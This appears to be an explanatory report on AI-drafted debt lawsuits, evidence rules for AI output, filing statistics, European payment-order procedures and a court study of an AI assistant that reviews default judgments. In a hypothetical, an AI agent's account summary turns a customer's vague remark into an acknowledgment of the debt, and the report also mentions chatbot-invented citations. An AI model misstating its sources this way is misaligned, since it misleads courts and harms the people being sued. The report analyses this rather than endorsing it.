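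The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because courts have seen few examples. Only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who responded to a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. That count would miss any fake convincing enough to go unchallenged. The survey also left out state courts, which handle most small claims. OpenAI and Meta warned in October 2026 that deepfakes could become a problem for American courts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

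The first step of Rule 901(c), producing evidence of fabrication, would be hard for a defendant without a lawyer. A Justice Department representative asked how anyone could do this if the fakes are undetectable. The committee's adviser replied that other clues may exist, such as which device a file came from. A defendant sued by a debt buyer will rarely have that device.

### An AI agent's account summary

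Suppose the debt buyer has an AI agent prepare its case against the woman with the old credit card. The agent reads the bank's spreadsheet row, thirty monthly statements and the recordings of two phone calls. It writes in a one-page summary that the bank charged off $2,600, that her last payment was in March 2022, that interest adds $400, and that she acknowledged the debt in a call. The buyer saves the page in its files and offers it in court as a business record.

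Some of the questions this raises have settled answers. The balance and the payment date come from the bank's records, and any human assertions in those records remain hearsay after an agent copies them. The buyer still needs a hearsay exception for each layer, just as it did for the spreadsheet row. The woman's own statements in the phone call are admissible against her because she is a party, but that rule covers only what she said on the recording. If she said "I had a card with them once" and the agent described this as acknowledging the debt, the agent added something she did not say.

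Under settled law, storing a document in a company's files does not make it a business record. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's account of an accident as a routine record of the railway, because the railway's business was running trains and the account was mainly useful in litigation. The same objection applies if the debt buyer has the agent write summaries only for accounts it plans to sue on. The buyer would have a better argument if the agent summarized every account on arrival and the staff used the summaries in their daily work.

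A certificate under Rule 902(13) could show that this agent produced this page on a particular date, but it would not settle whether the contents are true.

It is less certain whether the agent's sentences are statements at all. The business-records exception requires information from "someone with knowledge", and an agent is not a person. The buyer might therefore drop the exception and argue that the page, like the tack in *Lizarraga-Tirado*, is not hearsay. The committee's view that the hearsay rule is "likely" inapplicable to AI supports this argument, but it is only a committee's view. The comparison with Google Earth is also imperfect, because the same coordinates gave the judges the same tack, while an agent may select different facts or words when someone runs it again. An employee may also have told the agent what to conclude. If she asked for a page showing that the woman owes $3,000,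 a court could reasonably treat part of the result as her own assertion.

It is also unclear what Rule 901(b)(9) would require. The $400 of interest is accurate if the arithmetic is right. For a summary, someone would have to show that the agent copies figures correctly and does not leave out important facts, such as a letter from the woman disputing the balance. A company could test this on a sample of files with known contents, but there is no accepted standard for the sample size or the permitted error rate.

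A careful judge could avoid many of these questions by asking for the thirty statements. A buyer that has them hardly needs the summary as evidence, though it might use the summary to guide the judge through them. If the buyer does not have them, the agent cannot have read them, and the summary is based only on the spreadsheet row.

The revised Rule 707 might not apply to most of this page even if it were in force. It covers only AI output that would require an expert if a person presented it, and an ordinary employee can read out a payment date or add up a column. The rule would be more likely to apply if the agent had estimated a 93% probability that the woman at this address is the person who opened the account. Horizon's balances and the debt buyer's interest column probably fall outside the revised draft, because most people would not call fixed bookkeeping arithmetic artificial intelligence.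 The change that excluded emails and faxes from the rule may also have excluded ordinary accounting software.

### Uncontested cases

Rule 707 would give very little protection to defendants who do not respond to a lawsuit. It would bind only federal courts, unless states copied it. Its heading limits it to evidence presented "at trial", and a default judgment involves no trial. In many states, a defendant who does not respond is already treated as having admitted most of what a machine's output would be offered to prove. The notice the rule requires might also not reach a defendant who moved years ago.

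If a case went to trial and the defendant had no lawyer, somebody would still have to notice that the evidence came from an AI system and object to it. A judge could raise the point herself, but only if she knew how the plaintiff had produced the document.

If courts did enforce the rule in small cases, an expert would often cost more than the claim, and no debt buyer would pay one to prove a $3,000 balance. It might go back to sending the underlying statements, which would be good for the defendant. But it would be cheaper to have an employee read the agent's summary, copy the figures into an affidavit and swear that she has reviewed the company's records. The court would then receive a human statement from a named witness, with no sign that AI was involved, and Rule 707 would not apply. Lawyers asked Stephan and Jimenez whether they had checked the figures first, and in both cases it took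 a contested lawsuit to get an answer.

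## AI tools and agents that file lawsuits, 2023 to 2026

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get a computer to draft a lawsuit. People and companies now use software to prepare claims in three main ways. A person can ask a chatbot for a complaint and take it to court herself. A company can connect its account records to software that produces claims in bulk, as the Mel Harris law firm did in New York years before chatbots. An AI agent can collect the facts, fill in the form and give the claim to a person, who reads it, signs it and pays.

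Most research covers people who use chatbots. Much less is known about companies that file lawsuits in bulk, which pose a greater risk to the woman with the old credit card.

### Who signs and who answers for errors

JustClaim, a British company, opened its service to AI agents on 29 May 2026. According to JustClaim (2026), a user tells an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude who owes her money, how much and why. The assistant sends these facts to JustClaim, which prepares a claim and returns a link. She opens the link, corrects any mistakes, ticks the statement of truth and pays. JustClaim then prints the form and posts it to the County Court, which hears most ordinary money claims in England and Wales.

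A statement of truth declares that the signer believes the facts in a document, and a false one can be contempt of court. JustClaim promises that an agent will never sign one or enter card details, and it promises not to build a way around those steps.

The user bears nearly all the risk of an error in the claim. JustClaim's *Terms and Conditions* (2026) make her the author of every document and solely responsible for its accuracy, and cap the company's liability at the fee she paid. No legal regulator supervises JustClaim. The terms date from March 2026, before the agent service opened, and describe users filing their own forms, so they may not fully match what the company now does.

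In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which supervises solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield as the first law firm to provide legal services through AI. The start-up, which had five employees when it opened, helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK’s First AI-Only Law Firm* lists opening prices of £2 for a letter requesting payment and £50 for filing a claim. According to the SRA, Garfield takes a step only when the client has approved it, and the software cannot propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

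If Garfield's software got a date wrong, the client could hold a solicitor responsible, and the firm would be insured. A JustClaim user might recover only her fee. Both arrangements mainly concern the customer. The person being sued benefits only if the solicitors check claims more carefully because they are responsible for them.

By July 2026 Garfield's clients had started more than 600 claims, and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. That month Garfield reported its first win at trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees in a dispute over an oral agreement. Garfield had prepared the claim, the reply to a counterclaim and four witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case. AI drafting is relatively safe in a contested case like this, because the other side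 has a reason to look for mistakes.

### When a small claim is worth filing

A company that sues only for money should file a claim when:

chance of judgment × share recovered × amount claimed > cost of suing

Suppose a debt buyer has a 70% chance of getting a judgment on a $600 account, and collects on average 30% of what courts award it. These figures are illustrative. If the buyer sues, it will collect an average of 0.7 × 0.3 × $600, or $126. If suing costs $150, the buyer loses $24 on average, so it shouldn't sue. If software reduces the cost to $60, the buyer gains $66 on average. What it paid for the account doesn't affect the decision, because it has already spent that money.

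The lower cost also brings smaller debts into court. With the same percentages, the smallest balance worth suing over falls from about $714 to about $286. In the New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom said technology had made it possible to profit from smaller balances because "the marginal cost has gone down".

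Weaker claims also become worth filing. To break even on the $600 account, the buyer needs an 83% chance of judgment when suing costs $150, but only a 33% chance when it costs $60. In debt cases that chance depends largely on whether the defendant answers, so a buyer with poor documents might still expect to win 70% of the time.

AI can reduce labour costs but not court fees. In the example, the $150 might consist of a $50 court fee and $100 of labour, which software might cut to $10. The court fee would then be most of the remaining $60. Raising it would discourage bulk filing but would also keep out people with small, genuine claims. A rule that requires a bank's records is better targeted. If obtaining them cost the buyer another $70, suing would cost $130 and the claim would no longer be worth filing. The effect would last only as long as the records were expensive to get and the court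 refused judgment without them.

### More people suing without a lawyer

The same calculation applies to individuals, for whom a lawyer is often the largest cost. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which at least one party had no lawyer had long been about 11%, but it reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall.

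Nearly all of the growth in self-representation was among plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167. The growth was concentrated in types of case where people without lawyers were already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, with almost none in areas such as patents. Companies generally cannot represent themselves in federal court, so debt buyers are not part of this increase.

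These cases also produce more docket entries, which are the court's record of every motion, response and order. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than they had on average before ChatGPT, because there were more cases and more entries in each. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, by 23%, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

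Shah and Levy then ran 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share rose every year after that, reaching 18% (36 of 200) in early 2026. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so it does not measure how many self-represented people use AI.

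Vermont provides more direct evidence. Its federal court used to receive about 45 cases a year from people representing themselves, and in the 2024 fiscal year it received 1,121. In nearly all of the new cases, the plaintiff asked the court to order the immigration service to decide a delayed application. Applicants had been sharing instructions online. One widely read guide described asking Microsoft Copilot to write the petition and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to correct it.

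### Whether the new complaints are any good

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used a different method on much the same federal records. The share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. He also scored 12,842 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and certain other statutory cases on three features associated with AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before chatbots existed, so he counted only the increase over the earlier rate. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the increase was 13.9 percentage points.

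The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. They were also more likely to come from people new to the sample, which suggests that the increase did not come only from a few habitual litigants. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the unflagged ones. Cohen-Sasson found no sign that the flagged complaints won more often.

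The gap in dismissals may be partly an artefact. Flagged complaints became more common over time, so they tend to be newer, and a new case that has already ended is likely to be one that a judge dismissed quickly. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by comparing case outcomes within 180 days of filing, and found only small changes. Among self-represented cases that ended within that period, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. Both studies also concern complaints that people wrote mostly with older models. Current models may write better complaints, though they cannot supply facts that the plaintiff doesn't have.

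### Objections about cause and detection

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship and politics may have caused the rise in self-represented filings that Shah and Levy attributed to AI. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. The federal government was also withdrawing from consumer and civil rights enforcement that year, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

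Shah and Levy say the pattern is hard to explain without AI, but they do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Some of the objections can be answered from their own figures. In one of their two datasets, the self-represented share rose from 12.5% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2022, which only returned it to its 2019 level, but it then climbed to 19.9% by 2025. The federal retreat may have contributed to the jump in 2025, but the share had already risen sharply in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before the presidential election.

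Debt is a weaker explanation for this group, because people who fall behind on their bills mostly become defendants, and the number of cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Courts waive filing fees for people who cannot afford them, so hardship would probably have raised the proportion of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver. Cohen-Sasson also found that this proportion fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

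Georgetown Law also doubts the detector, Pangram. The study that Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy did not test it on legal documents, and some detectors wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language. Pangram raised only one false alarm among 800 older complaints, which is fairly reassuring in general but less so for self-represented immigrants, because the archive that supplied the complaints contains relatively few by people without lawyers. Detectors also miss reworded AI text, so the true share could be higher.

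AI therefore seems likely to account for a good part of the increase in people suing without lawyers, but neither study shows how much.

### Debt suits since 2022

Lawsuits have also surged in state courts, where the plaintiffs are companies. *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*, from the nonprofit National Center for State Courts, gives preliminary figures for cases in which a seller or creditor sues a buyer, a category that includes most debt collection. These cases rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025 in 12 states and territories. GBH News (2026) reported that debt cases in Massachusetts rose by 60% in two years.

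Some of the increase in debt suits was a return to normal, since creditors filed fewer during the pandemic. But in several places filings have risen well above pre-pandemic levels. In 2025 the Pew Charitable Trusts found almost twice as many debt cases in St. Louis County, Missouri, as in 2019, and the highest number on record in Alabama.

A few companies file a growing share of debt collection lawsuits. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs*, the ten most frequent plaintiffs filed 28% of Indiana's debt cases in 2019 and 47% in 2024. In Connecticut, their share rose from 64% to 80%. The debt buyer LVNV Funding increased its filings in four states nearly fivefold between 2019 and 2025. It filed 23% of all debt cases in those states in 2025.

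Contract cases, which include most debt suits, increased by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, while other types of civil case did not grow in the same way. In a June 2025 report, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) suggested that AI was partly responsible. Diane Robinson, an NCSC researcher, told Law360 (*More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*) that court administrators did not know for certain, but she thought AI was a possible cause because nothing in the economy explained the rise.

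This was a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it cannot have caused the 21% increase that year. There was also an economic explanation. Pandemic aid had ended, and Petersburg Pilot's *The number of debt collection cases in Alaska state courts is soaring* (2025) cites Federal Reserve figures showing record consumer debt and more people behind on their credit cards. Unpaid credit card debt leads to contract cases, not injury claims, so the difference between case types does not point to AI in particular.

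Household debt doesn't fully explain the growth in filings either. If more people falling behind were the only change, most creditors' filings would probably have grown at similar rates. LVNV's grew much faster than the total, so the company must have bought more accounts, sued on a larger share of them, or both. Cheaper filing could have encouraged this, but a debt buyer doesn't need generative AI to fill in a template from a spreadsheet. Separating these causes would require data on how many accounts LVNV bought, what each suit cost it and what software it used, and none of the published figures cover this.

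The link between AI and the rise in debt suits is therefore much weaker than the link between AI and self-represented plaintiffs. People still repeat the claim about debt suits as fact. In a notice about the NCSC's work, the Association of Prosecuting Attorneys states without qualification that debt collectors are using generative AI to mass-produce filings.

### Whether AI helps the person who is sued

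Defendants can use the same tools. R. Rex Parris, the mayor of Lancaster, California, used ChatGPT to draft his answer to a lawsuit. Within minutes, it also produced document requests and written questions for the other side. Such requests can be useful against a debt buyer, which may not have the documents. But Parris had been a trial lawyer for nearly 40 years and could tell whether the drafts were right.

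A chatbot could still explain to someone without that experience that phoning the plaintiff's lawyer does not count as answering the lawsuit, work out the deadline and draft a denial. It might also help her reopen a case she has already lost. According to Law360, a federal court in Connecticut set aside a default judgment in July 2025 at the request of a man without a lawyer, even though his AI-written filing cited cases that did not exist.

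AI probably helps plaintiffs more than defendants. A debt buyer can prepare one template and use it for thousands of accounts, while each defendant has to learn the procedure for a single case. Better drafting also can't help a defendant who never received the court papers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the tests AI models do well on measure legal reasoning, but people without lawyers often get stuck on procedure.

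Filing an answer can also cost a defendant more than it is worth. Suppose the $600 debt is disputed and an answer raises her chance of winning by 30 percentage points. The answer is then worth $180 to her. California charges more than that to file one, so unless a judge waived the fee, answering would not be worthwhile even if the drafting were free and perfect. Abolishing the fee might help her more than a better chatbot would.

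The fall in self-represented defendants in federal court fits this picture, but those courts hear few ordinary debt suits. None of the studies described here measured whether more defendants in state debt cases have filed answers since 2022, which would be a better test.

### Invented citations and the duty behind a signature

Courts have mostly encountered AI through citations to cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited fictitious cases generated by ChatGPT. In July 2025, a judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow for the same kind of error. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* counted 1,353 cases in a database of such incidents, 804 of them involving people without lawyers. In England, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported itself to the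 Solicitors Regulation Authority in 2026 after misleading the High Court with AI search results.

According to Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*, some American trial courts prohibit the use of generative AI to prepare filings, others require filers to disclose its use and confirm that they have checked the result, and others simply remind filers of the existing rules.

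Existing court rules already apply to papers drafted by AI. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a lawyer or self-represented person who signs a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis and that its factual claims have or will probably have evidence to support them. Many states have similar rules.

Fines work less well on people who can't pay them. The Decoder describes a plaintiff named Sauve, who was living in his car and used ChatGPT and Claude to file a new complaint with 50 additional documents. Court staff had to read and catalogue every document before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case. Because a fine would have had little effect, Schiltz ordered that any further filings from Sauve be shredded.

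Sanctions for invented citations also do little for defendants in debt cases, because debt complaints usually cite no cases. Their likely errors are a wrong balance, date or name. An opponent or a clerk can look up a fake case, but nobody outside the company suing can look up those details. Garfield's ban on proposing case law likewise prevents invented citations, but a client can still upload an invoice that the customer has already paid.

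### Approving claims in bulk

JustClaim's *File a Court Claim Online* advertises that filing takes five minutes. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC said he spent five to ten minutes on each foreclosure affidavit, so time does not distinguish a careful signature from a careless one. The main difference is what the signer knows. A woman who bought a faulty product for £500 was there when it broke and knows whether the shop refunded her, so she can spot an agent's mistake by reading one page. Stephan could not tell from reading an affidavit whether GMAC had overlooked a borrower's payment.

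JustClaim's *Issue court claims programmatically* describes a separate service that JustClaim is testing for companies that file claims in bulk. The company's software sends each claim as a block of data, including a statement of truth field with a name, a job title and the time of signing. JustClaim adds the legal wording. Its system checks that the required fields are present and valid, and later notifies the company if the court enters a default judgment. The published description does not mention a screen where the named person must read the claim, although JustClaim requires this step when an individual files through an agent.

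JustClaim offers discounts to companies that commit to 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 claims a year. If one director approved 50,000 claims over 250 eight-hour working days, she would approve 200 a day, or one every two minutes and 24 seconds. Ivan Jimenez worked at about that pace at Midland on his slower days. The service is still in private beta, and its price list doesn't show that any company files on this scale. A company could divide the work among several people, and JustClaim's contracts may require checks that its website doesn't describe.

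AI could make these approvals better than Stephan's. Before the director saw a claim, an agent could compare the balance with every statement and payment on the account, which would have taken GMAC's staff far too long. She would then need to read only the accounts where the agent had found a problem, plus a sample of the others to check for problems it missed. But a company that expects to win most of its cases by default has little financial reason to do this.

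The threat of contempt puts only limited pressure on signers to check claims, because under the English rules a false statement of truth is contempt only if the signer did not honestly believe it. A director who approves 200 claims a day without opening them may sincerely trust her company's accounts. If those accounts omit a customer's payment, she has probably not committed contempt, but the customer still has to answer the claim to avoid a default judgment.

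## How courts check claims that nobody contests, 1982 to 2026

An American default judgment looks much like any other judgment, even if nobody examined the claim. Germany has a separate procedure for undisputed debts, and its courts are open about not examining them. A creditor can get an enforceable order without producing any proof, but the debtor can stop it by returning a form.

### Germany's automated payment order

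The local court in Stuttgart began processing payment orders by computer on 1 October 1982, and the other German states gradually adopted the system, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report by that state's statistical office. It works as follows:

1. The creditor states who owes the money, how much and why.
2. The court issues a payment order without checking whether the debt exists. The FIM-Portal, a German government site that describes public services, explains that the person who receives the order must check this herself.
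3. The order arrives in a yellow envelope with a form for objecting. The debtor has two weeks to return it and needs to give no reason, according to the Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre.
4. If she objects, either side can have the case moved to ordinary proceedings, in which a court decides whether the claim is justified.
5. If she does nothing, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order and send a bailiff.

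According to the European e-Justice Portal, an objection filed after the deadline still counts if the court has not yet issued the enforcement order. After that, the court treats it as a challenge to the order itself.

If the woman with the old credit card lived in Germany, the debt buyer could get a payment order against her using only its spreadsheet row. But she could stop the order without a lawyer or any knowledge of the hearsay rule. The buyer would then have to decide whether it could prove the debt.

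Far more cases go through this procedure than through ordinary lawsuits. In 2023, Rhineland-Palatinate recorded 434,387 payment-order cases and only 34,459 new ordinary civil cases in its local courts, according to the Justizblatt Rheinland-Pfalz's *Übersicht über ausgewählte Geschäfte in der Justiz im Jahr 2023* (2024). North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, had 1,802,138 payment-order cases in 2025, 42% more than in 2021. That rise only returned the total to roughly its 2013 level, which figures in the state justice ministry's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026) imply was about 1.84 million.

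Most applicants for payment orders are businesses. In Baden-Württemberg, companies, lawyers and collection firms filed about 307,000 of some 337,000 applications in 2023, and private individuals filed about 15,000. Most applications arrive as data files. Some still come on paper as barcodes, and the court's scanners can read up to 70 of these a minute. An enforcement order follows an average of 42 days after the application. Bavaria's audit office (ORH) concluded in *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren* (2024) that the state's payment-order court had far too many staff for such an automated procedure.

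The rate of objection is harder to establish. The Stuttgart court has handled about 30 million cases since 1982 and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, so at most about a third of its cases ended without one. That third includes debtors who objected in time, debtors who paid and creditors who gave up. Some people object only after the court has issued an enforcement order. According to statistics on the Verkündungsplattform Bayern, Bavaria's official publication site, 26,689 civil cases that had begun as payment orders were closed in 2024, and a court had already issued an enforcement order in 24% of them.

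These figures don't show how many of the 20 million enforcement orders were for money that nobody owed. If a debtor misunderstands the yellow envelope or leaves it unopened, the claim gets no more scrutiny than one against an American defendant who defaults. The consumer centre in Hamburg warns that once a creditor has an enforcement order, it usually no longer matters whether the claim was justified.

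### The European version

The European Union has a similar procedure for cross-border debts, which applies in every member state except Denmark. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006* (2006), the creditor must describe its evidence but doesn't have to attach it. The court uses only the application form to examine whether the claim "appears to be founded", and it may automate this step. It must reject a claim that is clearly unfounded.

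The debtor has 30 days to object and need not give a reason. The court must send her the objection form and a copy of the application, and must tell her that it relied only on the creditor's information and did not verify it. The warning is useful because a person who receives an official document may assume that a judge has already found the claim correct.

### When judges must look unasked

Under a 1993 EU directive, unfair terms in standard consumer contracts do not bind the consumer. A borrower who never responds cannot object to such a term, so judges in several countries asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether national law had to let them raise the issue themselves.

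The first important ruling on payment orders, *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), concerned a contract term on interest for late payments. According to Housing Rights Watch's *Case C-618/10 Banco Español de Crédito SA v Joaquín Calderón Camino*, Spanish law did not let a judge assess such a term unless the consumer objected, even if the judge already had the necessary facts. The CJEU held that this restriction was incompatible with the directive.

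Spain had meanwhile taken judges out of most of these cases. From 2010, a court official called the *secretario judicial* handled payment orders that nobody opposed. The CJEU's *Finanmadrid EFC* (2016) describes one such case, in which a borrower had taken out a €30,000 vehicle loan at 7% interest. If he paid late, the contract allowed the lender to charge 1.5% a month and a €30 penalty for each missed instalment. He stopped paying in 2011, and the lender claimed €13,447.01 from him and three guarantors, none of whom responded.

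The official could check the formalities and compare the sum with the attached documents, but could not assess whether the terms were fair. His decision had the force of a final judgment. A judge in Cartagena learned of the case only when the lender asked her court to enforce it, and by then Spanish law barred the court from examining the contract.

The CJEU did not object to the official's role as such, but held that a court must be able to check the terms either before the order becomes final or when the creditor asks to enforce it. It saw a "significant risk" that consumers would not object, because the deadline may be too short, a defence may cost too much compared with the debt, or they may not know their rights. The creditor's application may also contain too little information for them to see what is wrong.

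American courts often treat silence as a concession. The CJEU's explanation of silence is more realistic, particularly its last reason, because a badly documented claim can discourage people from contesting it.

In *Profi Credit Polska* (2018), a Polish lender had borrowers sign promissory notes with the amount left blank. When they stopped paying, the lender filled in the sum and used the note to request a payment order. *Effectiveness of the UCTD revisited (once again)* (2018), a commentary on the ruling, explains that the Polish court could check only whether the note was formally valid, and could examine the loan contract only if the borrower objected.

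The CJEU found that Poland's conditions for objecting were unreasonable. A borrower had two weeks to object, had to set out her complaints with facts and evidence, and had to pay three-quarters of the court fee, while the lender paid a quarter. The court did not rule out all requirements to object first.

Countries differ a good deal in what they ask of a person who wants to object:

| Procedure | Time to respond | What the debtor must do |
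|---|---|---|
| German payment order | Two weeks | Return the form, with no reasons |
| European payment order | 30 days | Return the form, with no reasons |
| Spanish order in *Finanmadrid* | 20 days | State reasons briefly, through a lawyer and a court representative |
| Polish order in *Profi Credit Polska* | Two weeks | Give complaints, facts and evidence, and pay three-quarters of the court fee |
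| California debt suit | 30 days | File an answer and pay at least $225, unless a judge waives the fee |

California charges defendants a fee to answer a claim. The CJEU thought this kind of cost would keep people from defending themselves, though EU law does not apply in California.

### What the court must see

A judge who has only a promissory note or an application form cannot tell whether the contract is fair. In the case that led to a second *Profi Credit Polska* ruling in November 2019, the lender refused to give the courts anything but the completed notes. According to *Putting a brake on fast-track proceedings in consumer credit cases* (2019), the CJEU accepted lenders' use of blank notes in principle, but held that a judge with serious doubts about a claim must be able to demand the supporting documents.

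The following month, the CJEU extended this reasoning to the European payment order. Bondora, an Estonian lender, had asked courts in Vigo and Barcelona for orders against consumers. When the Vigo court requested the loan agreement, Bondora replied that neither the regulation nor Spanish law required documents for such an order. The CJEU ruled that courts could ask for a copy of the whole agreement.

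It is less clear whether judges must always ask for the contract terms. Santaló Goris argues in *Consumers' rights strike back!* (2019) that they probably must whenever the debtor is a consumer and the creditor has not supplied the terms, because the application form contains too little information for a judge. He suggests that the ruling could turn a procedure modelled on Germany's into one that depends on documents, at least for consumers.

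That would be difficult for a court that issues orders automatically and sees no contracts. Germany could argue that it meets the test in the first *Profi Credit Polska* ruling, since its debtors can object without giving reasons. But they have the same two weeks as the Polish borrowers, and an easy objection form doesn't help debtors who don't know that a term in their contract is unfair.

The rulings also leave a gap, because they concern the terms of the contract, not the creditor's arithmetic. The judge in Cartagena could have used the contract to assess whether 1.5% a month was unfair, but not to check whether the lender had failed to credit a payment. If the creditor is a debt buyer, the contract also won't show whether it owns the debt.

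### An audit of 188 default judgments

California's documentation statute requires more than a contract, including records of the balance and of each sale of the debt. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examined how well the Los Angeles Superior Court enforces these requirements, then tested whether AI could help. The team, which included Stanford computer scientists and legal academics, worked with the court's judges and research attorneys.

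The court's staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year. Worledge and colleagues estimate from the weekly workload and available hours that a research attorney spends four minutes on each request. The files in their sample averaged about 55 pages, which would leave less than five seconds a page.

The study used cases that debt buyers had filed in 2023 and 2024. About half came from a sample of requests for default judgment and half from a sample of judgments the court had granted. After exclusions, 188 cases remained, and the court had granted a default judgment in all of them. Three law students checked each file against seven requirements, and the majority decided whether the file met each one. A check took 14.1 minutes on average.

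They found three kinds of error:

- In 4% of cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, because the time limit for suing had expired or the file did not document the chain of title.
- In 10%, the debt buyer had requested more than it had claimed in its complaint, so the court should have reduced the judgment.
- In 32%, the debt buyer should have had to amend its papers first, for example because they did not support the balance at charge-off or the debtor's last known address.

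The categories may overlap, so adding them up would be unsafe. But all 188 files contained a valid sworn declaration and a document showing that the defendant had agreed to the debt, so a judge who looked only for a proper signature would have found nothing wrong with any of them.

The 4% represents only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The true rates for the other two figures could be anywhere from 7% to 15% and from 26% to 39%. If 4% of all 30,000 requests had major defects, the court would be granting about 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse, or roughly 600 to 2,400 allowing for sampling error. These estimates assume that the court grants nearly every request and that other creditors' papers are as defective as debt buyers'.

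The checkers' judgments were also imperfect. On the five requirements that any case failed, two checkers agreed on 88% to 97% of cases. Much of that agreement is to be expected when most files are in order. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. Using three checkers reduces the effect of individual errors but does not remove it.

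The court itself seems to have caught very few defects. Worledge and colleagues report that it rejected none of the 92 requests in one of their samples for failing these requirements, although six had major defects.

Still, the audit measures errors visible in the file, not whether the debts were owed. A wrong balance would pass all seven checks if it appeared in every document.

### How the AI assistant finds and checks quotations

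The team built a tool called the Default Assistant, which reads the file and recommends whether it meets each requirement. A court employee makes the decision. Take the date of the last payment, which determines whether the debt buyer sued in time:

1. Software converts the scanned pages to text and stores each page separately.
2. A search finds the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant to the question.
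3. A language model picks out the sentences and tables that it needs to answer it.
4. An ordinary text-matching program looks for each of these quotations in the original file. It replaces every match with the exact original wording and discards any quotation it cannot find.
5. The language model receives only the remaining quotations. It answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

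The employee can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page. This protects well against invented quotations, because a made-up payment date would fail the fourth step unless similar words happened to appear in the file.

The matching program can't detect when the model draws a wrong conclusion from a genuine quotation, though, or when the search misses a page. If the complaint lists a payment in 2022 and a statement on page 47 lists one in 2018, the assistant may quote the complaint accurately and never retrieve page 47.

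### The trial with law students

Worledge and colleagues then recruited 66 law students to review requests for default judgment. The students had 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's research attorneys. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. Both used a checklist, but only one saw the assistant's recommendations.

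Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement, a rise of 5.3 percentage points from about 88% to 94%. They were also 25.9% faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement. The largest improvements came on questions that required searching many pages. Students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors on the balance at charge-off.

The Pew Charitable Trusts have cited larger figures for the same project, 53% fewer errors and 33% less time. Those were the biggest gains on any single requirement in an earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, in which the average gain in accuracy was 5.6%. That version also reported an audit of only 100 judgments, which found that 4% should have been for a lower sum, compared with 10% in the larger sample.

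Average accuracy doesn't measure very well whether bad claims get stopped, because most files meet most requirements. In the trial, only 89 of 1,428 decisions involved a requirement that the file failed. A reviewer who marked everything "Satisfied" without opening any files would have been right about 94% of the time, the same score as the students with the assistant.

In reviews of a case with a major defect, students without the assistant caught the defect in 8 of 11 and students with it caught 9 of 11. The assistant helped more when the request exceeded the complaint, raising the number caught from 11 to 17 out of 18. It also reduced false findings of a major defect from 18% to 9% of the cases that had none.

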